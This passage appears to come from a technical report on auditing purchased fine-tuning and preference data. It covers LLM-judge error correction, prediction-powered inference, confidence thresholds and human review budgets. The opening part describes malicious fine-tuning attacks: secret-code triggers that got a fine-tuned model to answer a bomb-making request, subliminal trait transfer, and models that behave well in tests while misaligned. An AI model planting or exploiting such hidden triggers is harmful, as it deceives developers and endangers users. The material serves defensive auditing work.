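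When the agent could both read the dataset and question the models, it caught 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than with the dataset alone. The detection rate rose to 47.7% once the agent could also run the tailored benchmark, which let it try out triggers and codes it had found in the data. In one audit, the agent read three examples in a secret code, worked out the code, and used it to send both models a request for bomb-making instructions. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one answered the request.

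The headline detection rate of 56.2% is fragile because it depends on allowing a single false alarm, the difference between the 0% and 1% columns. Without it, the rate in the last row drops to 6.2%. Running ten audits and having another agent review them seems more robust. With only the dataset and questions, this raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

If one fine-tuning job in 100 were malicious, an agent with the headline figures would be right about only 36% of the jobs it flagged. But some of the false alarms pointed to real problems. A model fine-tuned on harmless text in Kashmiri sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, and a developer would want to know that even though nobody had attacked the model.

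Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate of the eight attacks. When the agent did catch it, this was often because prompts asking for "just the numbers" looked like an attempt to bypass safety training. The agent then asked questions in that style, which drew out harmful answers. A supplier could avoid that clue by varying the wording. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably break more codes, but that ability would help little with a file that contains no readable sign of the attack.

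### What takes the place of reading

The trait is still detectable in principle. SALVE recovered the favourite animal from number sequences by calculating which instruction would make the data probable. Neither a person nor an LLM judge does that calculation by reading, so sending such a dataset from the judge to a human expert adds work without providing a further check.

The useful evidence is in the dataset's history and in the trained model. A developer needs to know which model wrote, labelled or selected the examples, what instructions it had, and which base model it came from. Ordinary records of authorship often leave out the instructions and the selection rule. With a full record, the developer can test this teacher model directly, which is easier than inferring its traits from its output. But Cloud and colleagues warn that a model may behave well in tests and still be misaligned,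 so good test results for the teacher don't show that its data is safe.

Using a teacher with a different base model blocks the best-documented route for manipulation, but it does not prevent manipulation through carefully selected preference pairs. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that traits can pass between unrelated models when the teacher's prompts cover many subjects.

The developer should save a copy of the model before each training stage, then run the same tests on that copy and the newly trained model. This kind of comparison exposed the rise in sycophantic agreement in OLMo-3-7B. Programs can run thousands of these comparisons, but people have to decide which traits to test for and whether an unintended change is serious enough to discard the training run.

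## Dividing the work between code, LLM judges and people

Suppose a developer has bought 100,000 preference pairs, 60,000 from supplier A, 35,000 from B and 5,000 from C, and can pay for 200 hours of human checking. At three minutes a pair, that buys 4,000 judgments, so people can read at most one pair in 25. (All the figures for this dataset are invented.)

### From the cheapest check to the most expensive

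Code first checks formats, signatures and duplicates, and removes 4,000 pairs. Another 16,000 pairs have a stored answer or a test that shows which response is right. An automatic grader confirms the labels on 15,000 of these and rejects the other 1,000, which go back to the suppliers.

The other 80,000 pairs have no answer key, so an LLM judge reads them. It sees the two answers in both orders but not the supplier's label, and a program flags the pair if the judge prefers the "rejected" answer. It flags 9,600 pairs, or 12%. Reading them all would take 480 hours, so the developer has to choose:

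| Human work | Judgments | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs that the grader passed | 300 | 15 |
| Random pairs that the judge read | 1,000 | 50 |
| Extra random pairs from supplier C | 250 | 12.5 |
| Flagged pairs | 1,800 | 90 |
| Disputes about values | 400 | 20 |
| Tests of the reviewers | 250 | 12.5 |
| Total | 4,000 | 200 |

A person reviews a flagged pair when the LLM judge's confidence is too low to decide it. If two reviewers agree about the facts but prefer different answers, the pair goes to whoever has authority over the developer's written rules. The budget includes nothing for detecting hidden traits, because that requires trial models rather than readers.

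### What 300 clean examples establish

Reviewers read 300 random pairs from the 15,000 that the grader passed, and find no errors. If 1% of the pairs were bad, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Because the sample of 300 pairs contained no errors, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, or 150 pairs overall. For any error-free sample of n pairs, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. Three errors in the 300 would have raised it to about 2.6%.

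The limit hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so 300 examples would work as well for 15 million pairs. But lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean examples and 150 hours of review, which makes sampling a poor defence against rare poisoned examples. These limits also hold only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only 80% of errors, 300 clean examples put the limit at about 1.25%.

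### Correcting the judge's count

The judge's 12% is not the error rate, because the judge misses some bad labels and flags some good ones. To measure both mistakes, reviewers read 1,000 random pairs from the 80,000, without seeing the label or the judge's verdict. They find 100 bad labels. The judge had flagged 80 of these, along with 45 of the 900 good ones, so its detection rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 5%. If e is the true error rate in the whole set, the share of flagged pairs should be

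0.80e + 0.05(1 − e) = 0.12

which gives

e = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 9.3%

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). It dates from 1978 and also applies to medical screening tests. With these two rates, the raw count is too high when the true error rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%.

By this estimate, about 7,470 of the 80,000 labels are bad. The judge flagged about 5,970 of them and missed about 1,490. It also flagged about 3,630 good labels.

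The corrected figure has a 95% margin of error of about 2.0 points. The reviewers' own result, 100 errors in 1,000, has a margin of 1.9 points, so using 80,000 judge verdicts in this way made the estimate slightly less precise. Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges. They tested seven, including Claude Opus 4.6, against human votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a plain average of the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test for the judge.

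Prediction-powered inference, named after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), makes better use of the same data. It starts with the judge's average over the whole set and adds the average difference between people and judge in the sample. The judge flagged 125 of the 1,000 sampled pairs, or 12.5%, so the estimate is

12.0% + (10.0% − 12.5%) = 9.5%

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the sample is random, but a bad judge makes it imprecise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the judge a weight λ, chosen to make the margin as small as possible:

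10.0% + λ(12.0% − 12.5%)

Here the best weight is about 0.61, and the estimate is 9.7%. The sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged pairs than the whole set, so it probably also contained a slightly higher share of bad ones. The method therefore lowers the reviewers' figure a little.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 10.0% | ±1.9 points |
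| Correction for the judge's two error rates | 9.3% | ±2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.5% | ±1.6 points |
| The same, with a weight for the judge | 9.7% | ±1.4 points |

The four estimates are close, so for this delivery the choice of method mainly affects precision. It matters more for the next delivery if the developer reuses last month's sample. Suppose 20% of the new labels are bad and the judge, behaving as before, flags 20% of the pairs. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old difference of 2.5 points and gives 17.5%, while the correction for the two error rates gives (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.75, which is 20%. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains valid when the share of bad labels changes in this way, and that prediction-powered inference does not. A developer who can collect a fresh sample for each delivery should use prediction-powered inference with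 the weight, and otherwise the older formula.

Both methods can fail if the developer uses the 1,000 pairs for anything else first. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that margins of error are too narrow when the same data trained the predictor. Rewriting the rubric until the judge agrees with the reviewers on those pairs would have a similar effect, so the developer should use other examples to refine the rubric.

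Reviewers also can't add the flagged pairs they later read to the random sample, because they chose those pairs for being doubtful. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that combines judges with human labels assumes that the sampling plan doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this assumption.

### How much human reading a judge can save

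The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers'. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − ρ²) × (variance of a human verdict) / n

The judge's verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in the human ones, and only the rest still needs human labels. So n labels are worth n / (1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.7, that is

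1 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96

times as many. In the example the correlation is 0.68, so 1,000 labels do the work of at most 1,860. The judge saves up to 43 hours of reading, but the developer still has to pay for the first 50.

A cleverer formula would not help much. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased method can exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²). Their proof assumes that the verdicts are yes-or-no, that the pairs people label and the pairs only the judge reads are independent random samples from the same source, and that the method does not model how the verdicts depend on each item's content.

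The same paper also proves a limit on how much a judge can help evaluate new models. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates, then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, and using the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. This holds even for a judge that agrees with people 95% of the time.

For a dataset, the supplier's labels replace the evaluated model's answers. In the example, 90% of the sampled labels are right and the judge agrees with the reviewers on 93.5% of pairs, so the general limit applies but the factor-of-two theorem doesn't. If 95% of the labels were right, the same judge would agree with the reviewers on about 94% of pairs. The theorem would then apply, and each human label would be worth only about 1.5. A judge therefore becomes less useful for measuring the error rate as suppliers' labels become more accurate.

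In experiments with knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts did somewhat better. Dorner and colleagues also note that larger savings are possible where judging a task is much easier than doing it.

These limits apply only to estimating an average. A judge helps much more when people are looking for individual bad pairs. A reviewer finds a bad label in about one of every 11 random pairs, compared with about five of every eight flagged pairs.

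### Letting the judge decide when it is confident

The developer can accept the judge's decisions on flags where its confidence is high and have people decide the rest. This is better than discarding all 9,600 flagged pairs, which would throw out about 3,630 good ones.

This requires a measure of confidence. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the probabilities the judge gives an answer when it comes first and when it comes second. If those are 95% and 65%, the judge's confidence is 80%. A judge that is inconsistent between the two orders therefore gets a lower confidence score. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

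It also requires a threshold. A judge that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often, so the developer has to set the threshold on labelled data. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this as follows:

1. People label a random sample, typically 500 pairs in their experiments.
2. The developer chooses a target, such as at most 10% wrong verdicts, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
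3. Starting with the strictest threshold, a program counts the judge's errors above it. It then calculates the highest error rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. It loosens the threshold step by step and stops at the last point where that rate is within the target.

The developer draws 500 of the flagged pairs at random. Reading them takes 25 hours. Among the 250 pairs with the highest confidence, the reviewers reject 15 of the judge's verdicts. If the true error rate were 10%, they would find 15 or fewer errors only about 2% of the time, so the threshold passes. It would have passed with up to 18 errors.

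SCOPE would have accepted 24 verdicts. It requires the number of errors minus 10% of the number of accepted verdicts to be −1 or lower. SCOPE keeps the error rate within the target on average over all the labelled samples the developer might have drawn, so a threshold set from one particular sample can still give an error rate above the target. The method from Jung and colleagues limits how often that happens. Someone with a single dataset to check has only one sample, so this stricter guarantee seems more useful.

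The developer has to set this threshold using only the flagged pairs. Over all 1,000 random pairs, the judge agreed with the reviewers 93.5% of the time, so it would meet a 90% target without sending any pairs to a person, even though 36% of its flags were wrong.

How much work this saves depends on the data and the target level of agreement. Jung and colleagues used three models, passing each pair to a stronger model if the last one's confidence was too low. On Chatbot Arena data, where GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time, the three models decided 63% of pairs and met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When the researchers instead picked the loosest threshold that met the target on the labelled pairs, GPT-4 missed the target on new pairs almost half the time. People also disagreed more about the pairs that the models left undecided.

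In the *SCOPE* experiments, Llama 3.1 70B could decide 93.5% of RewardBench pairs at a 10% error target, but only 54.3% of MT-Bench pairs. Lowering the target to 5% reduced the MT-Bench share to 7.2%. Today's judges would probably decide more, but Badshah and colleagues left out ties, and including them would probably lower the share.

Other methods can be tried on a doubtful pair before it goes to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has the judge look up evidence when it is uncertain, which could settle doubts about facts but not about tone. When there are several answers to rank, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the best one. A person might then have to compare two answers instead of six.

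### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee applies only if the labelled pairs and the pairs the judge will decide come from the same source. If the threshold was set on February's travel questions and supplier B starts sending medical questions in March, the guarantee doesn't cover the medical questions. Small changes may do little harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and still met the target more than 90% of the time.

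An attacker can do more damage by looking for answers that the judge approves with high confidence. Even if the labelled sample includes some of these answers, a guarantee with a 10% error target allows 480 of 4,800 verdicts to be wrong, and all 480 could serve the same purpose.

The judge's confident errors cause a similar problem even when no one is attacking it. If these errors are common in the labelled sample, the program will tighten the threshold. But the guarantee applies to the average, so the judge could be wrong on every Welsh pair and still meet the target if there are few such pairs. The developer should break the errors down by supplier, language and subject as well as count them.

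### What the flagged pairs yield

The judge can now discard the more confident half of its flags, about 4,800 pairs, of which roughly 4,500 are bad and 300 are good. The other half contains about 1,470 bad pairs and 3,330 good ones. Reviewers have already read 250 pairs from this half to set the threshold, and they can read 1,300 more. That leaves 3,250 pairs unread, about 1,000 of them bad.

If the developer keeps the unread pairs, about 3.3% of the labels without an answer key will be wrong. Discarding those pairs lowers this to 2.1% but also removes about 2,250 good pairs, which seems worthwhile with more than 70,000 others to train on. To avoid losing rare subjects, Song and colleagues keep a record when hardly any other records in the dataset have it among their nearest neighbours.

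Most of the remaining errors are in pairs the judge never flagged, so reading more flagged pairs can't remove them. The only direct evidence about these errors is the 20 bad labels that the judge missed in the random sample, which are worth an hour of someone's time. If a dozen of them reward invented citations, for example, the developer can add a citation check and run it on the whole dataset.

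### Matching full human labelling with 6% of the work

Some researchers report far larger savings from choosing carefully what people read. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, claim to match full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. The program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Disagreement suggests that GPT-4o made a mistake.
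3. The program reverses the labels at the very bottom of the ranking, and people label the next ones up.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the machine labels that look safest. The process then starts again.

On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% of the human labels. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Human labels on randomly chosen examples helped far less. Repeating the process and removing doubtful machine labels were also essential. In a test with a weaker starting model, human labels without these two steps raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over five rounds, while the full method raised it by nearly 13.

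However, the researchers had changed some of the "human" labels used in these experiments. An appendix explains that they first trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth throughout, and also supplied them whenever the method called for a human label.

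The researchers altered the labels because both datasets contain many mistakes, and a method that looks for doubtful pairs will find a disproportionate number of them. Models trained on the altered labels also did better, beating a baseline model's answers 55.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 51.0% for the original labels. So the changes probably corrected more labels than they made wrong.

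But the procedure also made the test easier. One reward model removed the labels that are hard for a reward model to learn, and another then predicted the rest. Real annotators would have contradicted the "truth" on a quarter of the HH-RLHF pairs, and probably more often on the doubtful pairs that the method sends to people. The experiments are good evidence that carefully chosen labels are more useful than random ones, but they don't show that 6% is enough when the labels come from people.

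The same problem affects the claim that RLTHF beat full human annotation. Its win rate on HH-RLHF was 58.1%, against 55.7% for the "human" labels, which had been altered. A comparison with the original labels would have been more favourable to RLTHF, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the winners, so people did not confirm either result.

In the 80,000 pairs, 6% would be 4,800 judgments, or 240 hours, which is already over the budget.

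Newer work by Song and colleagues also supports targeting the checks, but with an LLM making the final judgment. They applied their neighbour method to HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, to find top-rated answers that made a model worse at predicting other top-rated ones. They paired these with similar low-rated answers and asked an LLM whether both had the same fault. The LLM confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 pairs chosen without the first step. Only 1–5% of the records in their experiments needed this closer look. It is unknown whether people would have confirmed the same 18 pairs.

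### How such a plan goes wrong

**The judge and the generator are related.** Suppose supplier B wrote most of its "chosen" answers with a model from the judge's family. The judge will tend to approve them and may flag only 6% of B's pairs, so the formula gives an error rate of (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 1.3%. If reviewers found errors in 35 of the roughly 350 pairs from B in the random sample, that rate would be about 10%, and the two figures can't both be right. The solution is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each supplier, or to use another judge for B.

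Unrelated models can produce the same kind of discrepancy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not work equally well for every model in a comparison, and the same is true of suppliers. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of supplier C's good pairs because of their informal style, a flag rate of 14% means that 5.7% of the labels are bad. The pooled correction would give an estimate of 12%, and the developer might drop a good supplier. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a version of the correction that allows the judge's error rates to vary between parts of the data.

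**Reviewers approve what the machine suggests.** A tired reviewer who can see the judge's verdict may just agree with it, a tendency called automation bias. This is hard to notice because it makes the results look better, so near-perfect agreement between reviewers and judge is a reason to worry. If reviewers had approved every verdict in the random sample, they would have reported 125 errors, the same pairs the judge flagged. The correction would have been zero, the 20 errors the judge missed would have gone uncounted, and under the threshold test the judge would have decided every flag by itself.

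To test whether seeing the verdict sways reviewers, the developer can give the same 100 flagged pairs to two groups and show the verdict to only one. If reviewers uphold 62% of the flags without seeing the verdict and 85% when they see it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This test uses 200 of the 250 judgments set aside for testing reviewers. A program can use the other 50 to show deliberately wrong verdicts on pairs with known answers and count how many reviewers object. In ordinary work, the tool should reveal the verdict only after the reviewer has chosen.

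Reviewers who work blind still make mistakes, and all the corrections depend on their verdicts being right. If 10% of labels are bad and reviewers reject all of those plus 3% of the good ones, they will report an error rate of 12.7%.

**The random sample includes too few pairs from a small source.** Only about 50 of the 1,000 pairs come from supplier C. If 10 of them are bad, C's true error rate could be from 10% to 34%. Checking 250 more pairs from C narrows the range. If 60 of the 300 are bad, the range is about 16% to 25%, and the developer should probably return C's file, because repairing its 4,000 remaining pairs by hand would take all 200 hours.

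Counting the extra pairs equally would skew the overall average, because C would make up 24% of the sample but only 5% of the data. Combined with the random sample, they would give 150 errors in 1,250 pairs, or 12%.

The random sample can still miss smaller sources of error. If one annotator at supplier A mislabelled all 80 of their pairs, the sample has about a 37% chance of containing none of them, and if it contained only one, that pair would look like an ordinary mistake. If the supplier has delivered the account names, a program can list the judge's flags by annotator, and this person would appear at the top with about 64 flags in 80 pairs.
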